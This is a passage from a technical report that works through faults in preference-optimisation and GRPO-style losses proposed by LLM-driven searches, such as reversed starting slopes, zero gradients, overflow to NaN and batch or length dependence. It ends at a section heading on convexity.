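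In practice, the logistic weights often vary much less. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured them while training a model to separate familiar from unfamiliar molecules. Misranked pairs had higher average weights than correctly ranked ones on all three datasets, but only by 15%, 28% and 32%. This may be because the logistic weight changes slowly near zero, as the columns at u = ±0.5 show.

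Several experiments cast doubt on the idea that misranked pairs should get extra weight. *FocalPO* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that DPO often fails to correct misranked pairs even though it weights them most. It instead gives more weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, and reports significantly better results than DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) trained with the ordinary DPO loss on subsets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the gap between the two responses' quality scores. Pairs with large gaps led to faster training and higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, while pairs with small gaps gave a weaker signal.

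Bad labels are part of the explanation. *PORT* (2026) split 128 pairs into halves by how clearly a diagnostic score separated the two responses. A reward model agreed with the true ordering on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs but only 59.4% of the others, not far above chance. The percentages are rough, with 64 pairs in each half, but the gap is wide. PORT's loss shifts more of the gradient to the well-separated pairs.

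The DiscoPOP log contains a small test of the same question. GPT-4 squared the logistic loss, which raises the weight at u = −10 from 1 to 20, and this version scored 7.601. PADLL, which halves the weight on every pair with a negative margin, scored 7.941, and DPO scored 7.888. Lu and colleagues also scored an official release of the same model trained with the DPO loss, which got 7.810, so scores can differ by 0.08 without any change of loss. The squared loss scored below DPO by much more than that, but PADLL's lead over DPO is too small to show that it is better.

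Some recent methods add information instead of changing f. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of flipped labels rises. It gives each comparison its own reliability weight, which can even reverse a label. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) addresses the choice of f. It concludes, consistent with the table, that f determines which examples the gradient prioritises, and it rescales the gradients to make training easier.

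These differences may matter less than they appear to. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, trained summarisation models with six shapes of loss over many values of β. All six had similar curves of quality against distance from the reference policy and reached about the same best quality. They differed mainly in the β that worked best, which was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. A candidate that fails at one β may therefore work at another, but no positive β can correct a weight with the wrong sign.

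### The first step

Every margin is zero at the start, so a loss that depends only on the margin gives every pair the same weight. The size of that weight has little effect, because AdamW, the optimiser in the DiscoPOP runs, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its magnitude. The sign still matters, and Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0 for every loss in their family so that the first update pushes the reward difference in the right direction.

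LRML does not meet this condition. When β and τ are both 0.05, the weight on its exponential part is σ(ρ), and the product rule gives the slope in ρ as three terms:

σ′(ρ)·[e^(−u) − log(1 + e^(−u))] + (1 − σ(ρ))·(logistic slope) + σ(ρ)·(exponential slope).

At ρ = 0, σ′ is 0.25, the bracket is 1 − 0.693, and the two slopes are −0.025 and −0.05. The total is

0.25 × 0.307 − 0.0125 − 0.025 = 0.0767 − 0.0375 = +0.039.

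DPO's slope at the same point is −0.025, opposite in sign to LRML's. Gradient descent on LRML therefore begins by lowering the margin, towards the rejected response. Apart from weight decay, the first AdamW step with LRML is the exact opposite of the first step with DPO on the same batch.

Both parts of LRML slope the right way, so the fault comes from the blend. As the margin grows, the weight shifts from a logistic loss worth 0.693 to an exponential loss worth 1, which adds to the total faster than either part falls. (The shift is this abrupt because GPT-4's code left β out of the weight.)

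Lu and colleagues write that the loss has, surprisingly, "negative gradients at the starting point", and suggest that this might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness. Taken literally, this conflicts with the calculation above and with their own figures. They place a local minimum of 0.786 at −2.37 and a local maximum of 0.878 at 1.44. Zero, where the loss is 0.847, lies between the two, so the loss is rising there. (Their table labels these positions as βρ, but the loss values match only if they are values of ρ.) The two misprinted versions of the formula also have positive slopes at zero, so a sign error in the formula does not explain the wording. Perhaps they used "negative" to mean "in the wrong direction", since a literally negative slope at zero would be unsurprising when DPO and SLiC both have one.

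GPT-4 made the same mistake in another loss in the log, an "annealed" loss meant to shift from a logistic to a hinge loss as training progressed. It uses the weights σ(−ρ) and σ(ρ). The hinge and the exponential both have a value of 1 and a slope of −β at zero, so the starting slope is again +0.039. This loss scored 7.669 and LRML scored 7.916, so a reversed starting slope evidently does not determine the score by itself.

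LRML can recover because margins do not stay at zero. Its slope is positive, which pushes margins in the wrong direction, only between the local minimum and the local maximum, and one update changes the margins of different pairs by different amounts. If the margins are normally distributed around zero and all respond equally to an update, the average slope is positive while their standard deviation is below about 3 and negative above it. Responses are often hundreds of tokens long, so a spread of 3 in total log-probability is small, and the push in the wrong direction may last only a few updates. Lu and colleagues report that LRML had the worst accuracy on evaluation pairs of the four losses whose training they plotted, but no evidence links that result to the first updates.

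A simple fix is to divide the logistic part by log 2, as Tang and colleagues do when they plot the losses together. Both parts then equal 1 at zero, so the bracket is zero and the slope becomes −0.018 − 0.025 = −0.043. The result is a new candidate loss, and only training could establish whether it is better than LRML. A search that computed the starting slope could run both versions to test whether the reversal helps, which the published experiments do not show.

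It also helps to record the value at zero, f(0), which is 0.693 for DPO, 1 for the hinge and 0.847 for LRML. If the first logged loss differs from f(0), something in the code does not match the formula.

### Pairs with no gradient

The adaptive-margin loss from the DiscoPOP log starts with a reasonable slope on some pairs and none at all on others. Write a for log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) and b for the same difference under the reference policy. GPT-4 wanted the required margin to grow with the model's confidence, so it subtracted |a| − |b| from the usual a − b. The loss is then −log σ(β·z), with

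z = (a − |a|) − (b − |b|).

When the policy gives the chosen response the higher log-probability, a is positive and a − |a| is zero, so z no longer depends on the policy and the gradient is exactly zero. When a is negative, a − |a| is 2a, so the slope is twice as steep as it would be without the added term.

At the start a equals b, so z is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, just as with DPO. The starting loss therefore doesn't reveal that pairs whose chosen response the reference policy already favours receive no gradient. The remaining pairs start with twice DPO's slope, −0.05, but their gradient also becomes zero once training raises a to zero.

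Length partly determines which pairs receive most of the gradient. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. The gradient will therefore fall mostly on pairs whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

The model scored 7.519, and GPT-4 suggested that the margin "might have introduced too much variability or penalization". The formula suggests the opposite problem, that a large share of the data may have had no influence. A program can check for this in seconds by drawing random log-probabilities, computing the gradient for each pair and counting the exact zeros. A hinge loss also produces zeros, but only beyond its target, so the test should record both the number of zeros and where they occur.

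### A jump that automatic differentiation misses

PADLL's smaller multiplier for negative margins makes the loss jump at ρ = 0, from 0.45 × 0.693 = 0.31 just below zero to 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.62 at zero. The loss therefore doubles when a pair's margin improves from slightly negative to slightly positive.

This does not affect training. PADLL's code finds negative margins with a comparison, which returns 0 or 1, and automatic differentiation treats that result as a constant. The *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* for JAX, a widely used numerical library, explains the general case with a step function. The function's gradient is zero on either side of the jump, and automatic differentiation systems also return zero at the jump itself. For PADLL, the computed slope is −0.01125 just below zero and −0.0225 from zero upwards. Both are negative, so every update raises the margin as intended.

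The model is thus trained on a different function from the one logged. The training function has PADLL's slopes but no jump, so it is an ordinary logistic loss with half the weight on negative margins. PADLL did well on held-out tasks, so the jump did no obvious harm, but it makes the loss curve misleading. Solving 0.9·log(1 + e^(−u)) = 0.31 gives u ≈ 0.88, so a pair that crosses zero has to reach a margin of about 18 before its loss falls back to what it was before the crossing. A developer who stopped training because the loss was rising could stop just as the model was improving.

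Comparing the computed gradient with a finite difference reveals the jump. With a step of 0.01 on each side of zero, the finite difference is about 0.31/0.02, or 15.6, while the computed slope is −0.0225. Random margins will rarely be close enough to zero to reveal the jump, so the test has to include points just on either side of zero and of any other threshold in the code.

### Losses without a lower bound

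If a loss has no floor, gradient descent can keep lowering it indefinitely. The logistic loss also has no minimum on a single verdict, but its floor is zero, so its slope flattens as the margin grows. The simplest loss without a floor is −u, whose weight is 1 at every margin. It rewards a higher ratio of chosen to rejected probability without limit. According to PyTorch's notes on its DPO loss, which follow the original DPO work, the changing weight σ(−u) prevents the degeneration that this kind of ratio objective causes.

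Researchers have studied this failure most closely in unlearning. The obvious method, gradient ascent, maximises the usual training loss on the text to be forgotten. This is the same as minimising log π(y|x), which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and the quality of forgetting improved only briefly before falling too. In a simple classifier, the paper shows that the gradient on an example keeps a constant size even after the model has forgotten it, so the parameters keep moving away at a constant speed.

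The proposed alternative, NPO, applies the DPO loss to the rejected response alone. With r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

(2/β)·log(1 + e^(βr)).

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's steadier training to this lower bound, which holds for any finite β. The loss's slope in r is 2σ(βr), which is 1 at the start, the same as for gradient ascent, and shrinks as r falls. As β approaches zero, the slope approaches 1 everywhere and NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also notes this limit.

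In a toy calculation where training lowers r at a rate equal to the slope, gradient ascent lowers r by 1,000 after 1,000 units of time. NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by about 53 in the same time, and its slope drops to 0.01. NPO still has no finite minimum, so r continues to diverge, but more slowly.

It would be tempting to reject every candidate that lacks a lower bound, but that rule would exclude an established preference loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which corrects for labels that are flipped with a known probability ε. Writing L(u) for the logistic loss, it is

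[(1 − ε)·L(u) − ε·L(−u)]/(1 − 2ε).

For large u, L(u) approaches 0 and L(−u) is close to u, so the loss approaches −εu/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the loss is −1.25 at u = 10 and −12.5 at u = 100. The gradient weight is 0.625 at u = 0 and never drops below 0.125, so training keeps increasing the margins of pairs the model has already learned.

Robust DPO does have a floor on average. If a share ε of the labels really is flipped, the two L(−u) terms cancel in the average over labels, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. This holds only when both versions of the label are included. With one label per pair, a large network can raise each margin separately, and the loss sets no limit on how far. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a popular open-source training library, nevertheless offers this loss as a standard option and recommends an ε of 0.1.

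The sign in front of the second term determines whether the loss has a lower bound. With a plus sign and no denominator, the formula becomes ordinary label smoothing, which is bounded below and, for ε = 0.1, has its minimum at u = 2.2. A language model can turn either loss into the other by dropping or adding one minus sign, and both would pass a test of output shape. A screen should evaluate a candidate at u = 10, 100 and 1,000 and report whether the value keeps falling in proportion to u. If it does, whoever proposed the loss should justify this behavior and plan when to stop training.

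### Losses with an upper bound

An upper bound matters for a different reason. It limits how much a single wrong label can cost. Suppose a share ε of labels is flipped at random. The average loss on a pair is then (1 − ε)·f(u) + ε·f(−u). If f(u) + f(−u) equals a constant c at every margin, this simplifies to

(1 − 2ε)·f(u) + εc.

A loss ℓ is called symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is the same for every margin u. If each label is flipped with the same probability ε below one half, the expected value of a symmetric loss is the clean loss, rescaled and shifted, so the noise doesn't move the minimiser. The sigmoid loss σ(−u) is symmetric because σ(−u) + σ(u) = 1. The logistic loss is not symmetric, because its sum rises from 1.39 at u = 0 to about 10 at u = 10. Flipped labels therefore penalise confident predictions and pull the minimiser back towards zero.

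*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) explains how boundedness helps a loss that is not exactly symmetric. If f always lies between two limits, then f(u) + f(−u) can vary by at most twice the distance between them. A bounded loss is therefore never very far from symmetric, while the sum for an unbounded one can grow forever. (Boundedness isn't strictly necessary. The loss 1 − u is symmetric too, but it has no floor.)

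DPO's loss has no upper limit, but its weight never exceeds 1. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) study how a flipped pair affects the trained parameters as the model's margin against the given label grows. For DPO the influence levels off at a constant above zero, and for IPO it grows without limit. They prove that the influence does not return to zero under DPO, IPO or any of three noise-resistant variants of DPO.

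Hölder-DPO multiplies a flipped pair's weight by σ(u)^γ, where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, the weight is σ(u)·σ(−u), the same as for the sigmoid loss. It is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.00005 at u = −10, where DPO's weight is nearly 1. The trained model also flagged pairs with suspect labels in a well-known public dataset of human preferences, for which earlier work had reported over 25% inconsistent feedback. Removing those pairs improved several alignment methods.

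Pairs that are hard but correctly labelled also lose their weight under a bounded loss, so if a model starts out badly wrong on something important, the loss may never correct it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) discusses ROPO as the method closest to its own. ROPO compromises by mixing a sigmoid-based loss with the original one. The problem is smaller in preference training because all margins start at zero, where the sigmoid loss has half of DPO's weight. A pair loses almost all its weight only if training on the other pairs first drives its margin far below zero.

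An upper bound on the weight therefore makes sense when many labels are wrong, but less so when experts have checked the labels and the difficult pairs matter most. A filter with no information about the data can report the weight at u = −10 but has no basis for rejecting a loss because of it.

### Overflow in LRML

A loss function that is mathematically harmless can still fail when run as code. Lu and colleagues tested LRML at a range of β values on a task where GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to write positive film reviews. At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked, then was logged as 0, and the model's outputs were NaN ("not a number", from an undefined calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss may be responsible, and that gradient clipping could help.

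Another explanation follows from the formula. The largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10^38, or e^88.7, so when u falls below −88.7, e^(−u) overflows and the computer stores infinity. By then its weight σ(u/τ) is the logistic function at about −1,774, which the computer rounds to exactly 0. The code multiplies the two, and 0 × ∞ is NaN. This happens only because of the order of the operations. In exact arithmetic, the product at that point is about e^(−1,685), effectively zero, and LRML is just a logistic loss.

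The margin at which this happens is −88.7/β:

| β | Margin below which LRML returns NaN |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1,774 |
| 1 | −88.7 |
| 2.5 | −35.5 |
| 5 | −17.7 |

Normal training does not reach a margin of −1,774, so the fault did not appear at the β used in the search. A margin of −35.5 is much more plausible, because two responses of 60 tokens each reach it with an average shift of 0.3 per token in the wrong direction. A single such pair makes the batch average NaN, and the next update then makes every parameter NaN.

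This account fits the pattern that Lu and colleagues report. Their plots of converged models go up to β = 1, and the collapses occurred at β = 2.5 and 5. For very negative u the loss is close to −u, so it would climb towards 88 on the affected pair just before the overflow, which would look like a spike. The logged value of 0 could come from Hugging Face's trainer, which by default leaves NaN losses out of its logs. According to *Add nan/inf logging filter*, the code change that introduced this behaviour, the trainer substitutes the average for the current logging window. If every loss in the window is NaN, that average would stay at its starting value of zero.

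In theory, a large gradient is a weaker explanation. The slope of LRML with respect to u never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and it peaks at about 0.82 in the non-convex part. At any β, the non-convex part therefore produces a smaller gradient than the hinge loss does at the start of training. Gradient clipping, which Hugging Face's trainer already applies by default, would not prevent the overflow either, because it divides the gradient by its overall norm, which is NaN if any component is NaN.

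Still, the two explanations can both be true, since an unstable early phase could be what drives a margin down to −35. No published log identifies the first NaN. Hugging Face provides a tool that finds the first layer to produce an infinite or NaN value. If the loss were at fault, every layer should give finite values until the update after the first NaN loss. Retraining at β = 2.5 with the overflow removed would be a more direct test.

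Removing it takes one line. Instead of multiplying the weight by the exponential, the code can add their logarithms and exponentiate once:

σ(u/τ)·e^(−u) = exp(log σ(u/τ) − u).

At u = −100 the exponent is −2,000 + 100 = −1,900, and the result is 0, as it should be. When τ = 0.05, the exponent is negative at every u, so the exponential cannot overflow. With τ above 1, the exponential would grow faster than its weight shrinks, and the loss itself would grow exponentially. PyTorch has a stable function for log σ, which GPT-4's code already used for the logistic part.

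A more obvious repair, which a programmer or a language model shown the error might try, is to keep the old formula and use a conditional to select the logistic loss wherever u is very negative. The loss is then finite, but its gradient is still NaN. JAX's documentation warns that a NaN in either branch of such a conditional reaches the gradient whatever the condition, and a PyTorch forum thread, *Unexpected NaN gradient propagated when applying boolean conditions*, shows the same behaviour. This happens because the unselected branch receives a gradient of 0, which the chain rule multiplies by infinity or NaN, which gives NaN.

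The DiscoPOP unit test did check for NaN values, since an error message in the log comes from PyTorch's `isnan` function. LRML passed, so the test inputs cannot have been extreme enough to produce one. Evaluating both the loss and its gradient at u = −100 would have caught the original fault and also the repair that fixes the loss but not the gradient.

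## What the loss should not depend on

The checks so far change the margin and watch how the loss responds. It is just as useful to change something that ought to make no difference. A loss is invariant to a change if the change leaves its value the same, or shifts it only by a constant, which has no effect on the gradient. Five changes matter most for preference losses and policy objectives:

| Change | Good reason for the loss to respond | Typical fault |
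|---|---|---|
| Rescaling β and the margin in opposite directions | A threshold meant in natural-log units | Code that mixes ρ with βρ |
| Reordering the batch | None, if the data are shuffled | Weights attached to positions |
| Replacing the other examples | The method compares answers to one prompt | Statistics of a tiny random batch reshape the loss |
| Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt | The loss judges single responses | Equal rewards still produce a push |
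| Lengthening a response | Deliberate length normalisation | A division by length that the formula lacks |

Unless the text credits a source, the calculations in this section are this report's own.

### The units of the margin

In the DPO derivation, β converts a margin in natural-log units into a difference in reward, so doubling β and halving the margin leaves u, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A program can test this by calling the loss function twice. The DPO loss is 0.644 both at β = 0.05 and ρ = 2 and at β = 0.1 and ρ = 1. GPT-4's original code for LRML returns 0.874 for the first pair and 0.835 for the second.

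Lu and colleagues found this fault in five of their seven catalogued losses: LRML, DBAQL, AQL, AQFL and PFL. The code did not multiply the margin by β before applying other operations to it, so the loss changes shape as β changes. They noticed this only after the search, in which every run used β = 0.05. They warn that a model trained with another β might fail to converge or might collapse. They fixed all five losses as already described for LRML, by replacing ρ in the code with βρ/τ, where τ = 0.05. They also suggest that future searches should require losses to multiply the margin by β first.

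The same care applies to constants. GPT-4's first proposal in the log subtracted 0.1 from ρ as a margin, an idea from support vector machines. At β = 0.05, this moves u by only 0.005, while the hinge loss has a margin of 1 in u, or 20 in ρ.

PFL contains no β. GPT-4 designed it to emphasise pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, where the rejected response still has the higher log-probability, and it applies twice the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ρ) to them. Without β, the hinge reaches zero at a margin ρ of 1 instead of 20. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45. Once training has narrowed that gap by 1, the gradient is zero, so PFL stops correcting the pair while the policy still favours the rejected response by 14. Using βρ/τ in place of ρ makes PFL respond to β but doesn't fix the problem, since the two are equal at β = 0.05. PFL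 had the lowest raw win rates of any loss in the AlpacaEval tests, although those tests don't isolate the cause.

### LRML at other values of β

Whether LRML's first step goes the wrong way depends on τ. Measured in u and with τ left free, the starting slope calculated earlier is

0.0767/τ − 0.75.

This has the wrong sign only if τ is below 0.0767/0.75, or about 0.10. In the original code β takes the place of τ, so the fault comes and goes with β:

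| β | Starting slope in u, original code | Starting slope in u, repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +6.92 | +0.78 |
| 0.05 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| 0.1 | +0.02 | +0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.44 | +0.78 |
| 1 | −0.67 | +0.78 |

With the repair, the first step therefore goes in the wrong direction at every β, including values where the original code starts in the right direction. Choosing τ = 0.2 would have given a slope of −0.37 and a correct first step, but nobody had trained with the resulting function.

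The repair also widens the region where the slope is wrong. The region's ends stay at about −0.119 and 0.072 in u, so in ρ it runs from −2.4 to 1.4 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01 it runs from −11.9 to 7.2, compared with −4.1 to 3.4 in the original code. Lu and colleagues used the repaired code in their film-review experiment, and at β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. They suspect it was caught in the local minimum. The wider region is consistent with this, because a margin that starts at zero would have to rise by 7.2 against the slope before the loss began to push it upwards.

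### The order of the batch

Shuffling a batch should reorder the losses of the individual pairs without changing them. GPT-4's "decaying weights" loss violates this requirement. It multiplies the DPO loss of the last pair in the batch by 1, the one before by 0.9, the one before that by 0.81, and so on, then divides by the sum of the weights. The weights were meant to give more importance to the policy's recent decisions. But the policy evaluates the whole batch at once, and a pair's position in a shuffled batch doesn't show how recent it is, so the weights favour some pairs at random.

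The search used two pairs per processor, so the weights were 0.9 and 1, and the model scored 7.872, close to DPO's 7.888. With 16 pairs per processor, the last pair would count almost five times as much as the first. The label-smoothed loss had just scored 6.425, and GPT-4 took the higher score as a sign that emphasising recent samples can help. It then adapted the idea into PADLL, one of the search's better losses, but a search can't count on wrong conclusions leading to useful losses.

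### The other pairs in the batch

DPO's loss on one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch, but DBAQL's does. DBAQL blends a logistic and an exponential loss, with weight σ(V) on the logistic part, where V is the variance of the margins in the batch. Each processor computes V from its own pairs, so if it has two pairs with margins ρ₁ and ρ₂, V is (ρ₁ − ρ₂)²/2. A pair with a margin of zero then has a loss of 0.847 if the other pair's margin is also zero, and 0.693 if the other pair's margin is 20.

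With one pair per processor, DBAQL's sample variance is 0/0 and the loss is NaN. AQFL uses the standard deviation and fails in the same way. Both losses passed the unit test, whose error messages use a batch of ten as the example. DPO with 128 pairs per update gives the same average gradient however the pairs are split between processors, but with DBAQL or AQFL the gradient depends on the split, which a developer may not realize.

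The variance also changes DBAQL's gradient, because automatic differentiation passes through V. Near a margin of zero, the logistic loss is worth 0.693 and the exponential loss 1, so shifting weight to the logistic part lowers the total. The loss can therefore fall simply because two margins move apart. Take margins of −0.5 and 0.5, which give V = 0.5. The ordinary part of the slope is about −0.034 for each pair. The variance adds

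2 × 0.235 × 0.307 × 1 = 0.144

to the slope of the lower pair and subtracts the same from the higher one. Here 0.235 is the slope of σ at V, 0.307 is the gap between the two losses, 1 is the distance between the margins, and the factor of 2 appears because V affects both pairs. The lower pair's slope is then +0.11, so gradient descent pushes it towards the rejected response. This happens while two margins near zero are between roughly 0.24 and 2.9 apart. Margins that far apart soon become common, so the effect probably fades early, as with LRML. A test of the starting slope would miss it, because all margins are equal at the start and V has no gradient there.

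DBAQL had the highest score in the search, 7.978, but did worse than DPO in both length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons. The published results do not show whether its dependence on other examples in the batch contributed to this.

AQL also depends on the batch, through a "moving quantile" of 0.5 + 0.01·(σ(mean margin) − 0.5). This quantile always stays between 0.495 and 0.505, and β shrinks its effect further, so the dependence is negligible. A test should report how much a pair's loss changes when the other pairs in the batch change, as well as whether it changes.

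Some losses deliberately use statistics from the whole batch. The pairwise version of KTO, one of the four losses in GPT-4's opening message, averages log-probability changes over the batch to estimate the KL divergence. KTO's theory requires that estimate, but nothing in DBAQL's design explains why a pair should count differently when another pair in the batch is unusual.

### A constant added to every reward

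The DPO derivation relies on the fact that adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and every loss that depends only on the margin has the same invariance.

The "reinforced margin" loss in the DiscoPOP log depends on more than the margin. It applies one logistic loss to the chosen response's change in log-probability and another, with the sign reversed, to the rejected response's change. If both change by c, the loss is close to log(1 + e^(−βc)) + log(1 + e^(βc)), which is smallest at c = 0. It therefore penalizes shifts that leave the margin unchanged, such as both responses becoming less likely by the same factor. That aim is defensible, but the model trained with it scored only 7.525.

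In reinforcement learning, GRPO gets the same invariance by subtracting the group's mean reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out why subtracting a baseline B is safe if B does not depend on the sampled response. Its average effect on the gradient is

E[B·∇log π(y)] = B·Σπ(y)·∇log π(y) = B·Σ∇π(y) = B·∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to one.

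SA-GRPO, one of the algorithms from the POISE search, replaces the group mean with a mixture, α × group mean + (1 − α) × batch mean, and divides by a fixed number. Rearranging the numerator gives

(r_i − group mean) + (1 − α)·(group mean − batch mean).

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. If all those responses have the same reward, the first term is zero and only the second remains. For example, with α = 0.5, a batch mean of 0.4 and a divisor of 0.5, each response in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of −0.4 and each in an all-correct group gets +0.6, even though the rewards within each group give no basis for preferring one response to another.

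Xia and colleagues report that SA-GRPO scored 34.5 overall against 47.8 for GRPO. On the three benchmarks that allow one attempt per problem, SA-GRPO scored within 1.5 points of GRPO. On the three that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, it scored 20.0 against GRPO's 50.0, 13.3 against 26.7, and 54.2 against 84.3. The model seems to have lost variety more than skill, as if its 32 attempts had become nearly identical.

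The extra push could produce that pattern. As argued above, it nearly averages out over many samples, but within a single update it reinforces whatever the model happened to write on easy prompts. However, SA-GRPO also fixed the scale of the advantages and changed the regularisation, so the batch mean may not be the cause.

A push on uniform groups is not always harmful either. FA-GRPO, from the same search, deliberately gives −0.5 to each wrong answer in a group where every answer fails, and −2 if the format is invalid. It scored 49.9, above GRPO. NGRPO, described by Shen and colleagues, also pushes deliberately, by adding an imaginary response with the maximum reward to the group. With eight wrong answers and one imaginary correct one, the mean is 0.111 and the standard deviation 0.314, so every wrong answer gets −0.35. In both methods the push depends only on the prompt's own group, whereas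 in SA-GRPO it also depends on which other prompts are in the batch.

### Invalid answers in the same group

Comparing answers within a group can reinforce some wrong answers when other failures are penalized more heavily. AV-GRPO, the POISE variant that introduced a new scaling term, also had a strict penalty for invalid formatting. Suppose, for illustration, that four invalid answers each get a reward of −1, three valid but wrong answers get 0, and one correct answer gets 1. The mean is −0.375, so the valid but wrong answers are above it and get a positive advantage. Training then makes them more likely. With these rewards, this happens whenever invalid answers outnumber correct ones.

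This is consistent with the rewards, since a valid wrong answer does earn more than an invalid one. But the sign of a wrong answer's advantage now depends on how many other answers broke the format, which is unrelated to its own reasoning. Xia and colleagues' system identified the problem and proposed validity masking. The new algorithm, VM-AV-GRPO, computes the mean and deviation from valid answers only and gives invalid ones a fixed penalty. In the example, the mean over the four valid answers is 0.25, so the wrong ones fall below it.

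VM-AV-GRPO was the best algorithm of the search, scoring 52.5 against AV-GRPO's 50.9. It also added smoothing, a length adjustment and a new entropy control, so the gain can't be attributed to masking alone. The smoothing adds constants to the count of correct answers and to the total, which keeps the mean away from 0 and 1. As a result, answers get nonzero advantages even when all the rewards in their group are equal. With both constants at 1, for example, eight valid wrong answers have a smoothed mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so each gets an advantage of about −0.33.

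### The size of the rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also makes the advantages invariant to the scale of the rewards. This is convenient when rewards come in arbitrary units, but it can turn a trivial difference into a large one. If eight answers are all wrong and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for being short, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005. The short answers then get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the short answers had been right. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards determine the advantages whenever all answers are right or all are wrong, and its experiments use plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

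The division also changes how much each prompt counts. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies these formulas to a Llama model's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and finds that the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This is a fault only if the developer does not want rare successes to count for more.

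### Response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so each token in a longer response gets less weight. With an advantage of −0.38, each token of a wrong answer gets −0.0038 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.00038 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

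The PPO formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that division in all five open-source PPO implementations they list. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Unlike GRPO's division, which is in the published formula, PPO's is a mismatch between formula and code. A simple test can detect it by comparing the gradient on a single token in each of two responses that have the same advantage but different lengths.

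Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the standard deviation. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO avoided this continued growth, and its wrong answers on benchmarks were much shorter. At least some of the growth in length came from the loss, though researchers had often read it as a sign of emerging reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a related pattern in a simpler setting, where fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

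The bias can also shorten responses. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model lists the objects in crowded images, and early in training its shorter lists are more likely to have positive advantages. Dividing by length strengthens the gradient on those short lists, which teaches the model to report fewer objects.

Shen and colleagues note that removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, gives gradients with higher variance. Another option is to average over all tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this for a model with brief and long modes of reasoning, because averaging within each response would have given weaker gradients to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. But equal weight per token gives long responses more total influence. Suppose one correct answer has 200 tokens and seven wrong ones have 1,000 each. The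 advantages are 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for each wrong one, which cancel exactly if every response has equal weight. Multiplied by length, they total about 529 for the correct answer and −2,646 for the wrong ones, so the wrong answers have five times the influence. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory.

Length also matters when a method corrects for responses having been written by an older version of the policy. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes their geometric mean instead, which limits extreme values. *VESPO* (2026) objects that this treats very different responses alike. If the policy has raised each token's log-probability by 0.01, the exact ratio is 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 1,000, while GSPO's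 ratio is 1.01 for both.

DPO's derivation sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the margin depends on response length. Raising the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.05 adds 2 to the margin for a 40-token response and 20 for a 400-token response. Some methods, including SimPO, use the average per token instead. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, averaging reduces the gaming of benchmarks through response length but can make models worse at following instructions, and the sum remains more common in production. A search should therefore accept either version if the intended one is stated in the proposal and the code matches.

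## Whether a loss needs to be convex in the margin

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth loss, this means the slope never decreases as the margin grows. The logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses are convex, but LRML is not. Lu and colleagues suggest that a good objective may need to be non-convex, although the theory they build on assumes convexity. Anyone running a search therefore has to decide whether to enforce it. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless credited to a source.

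### Margins and parameters

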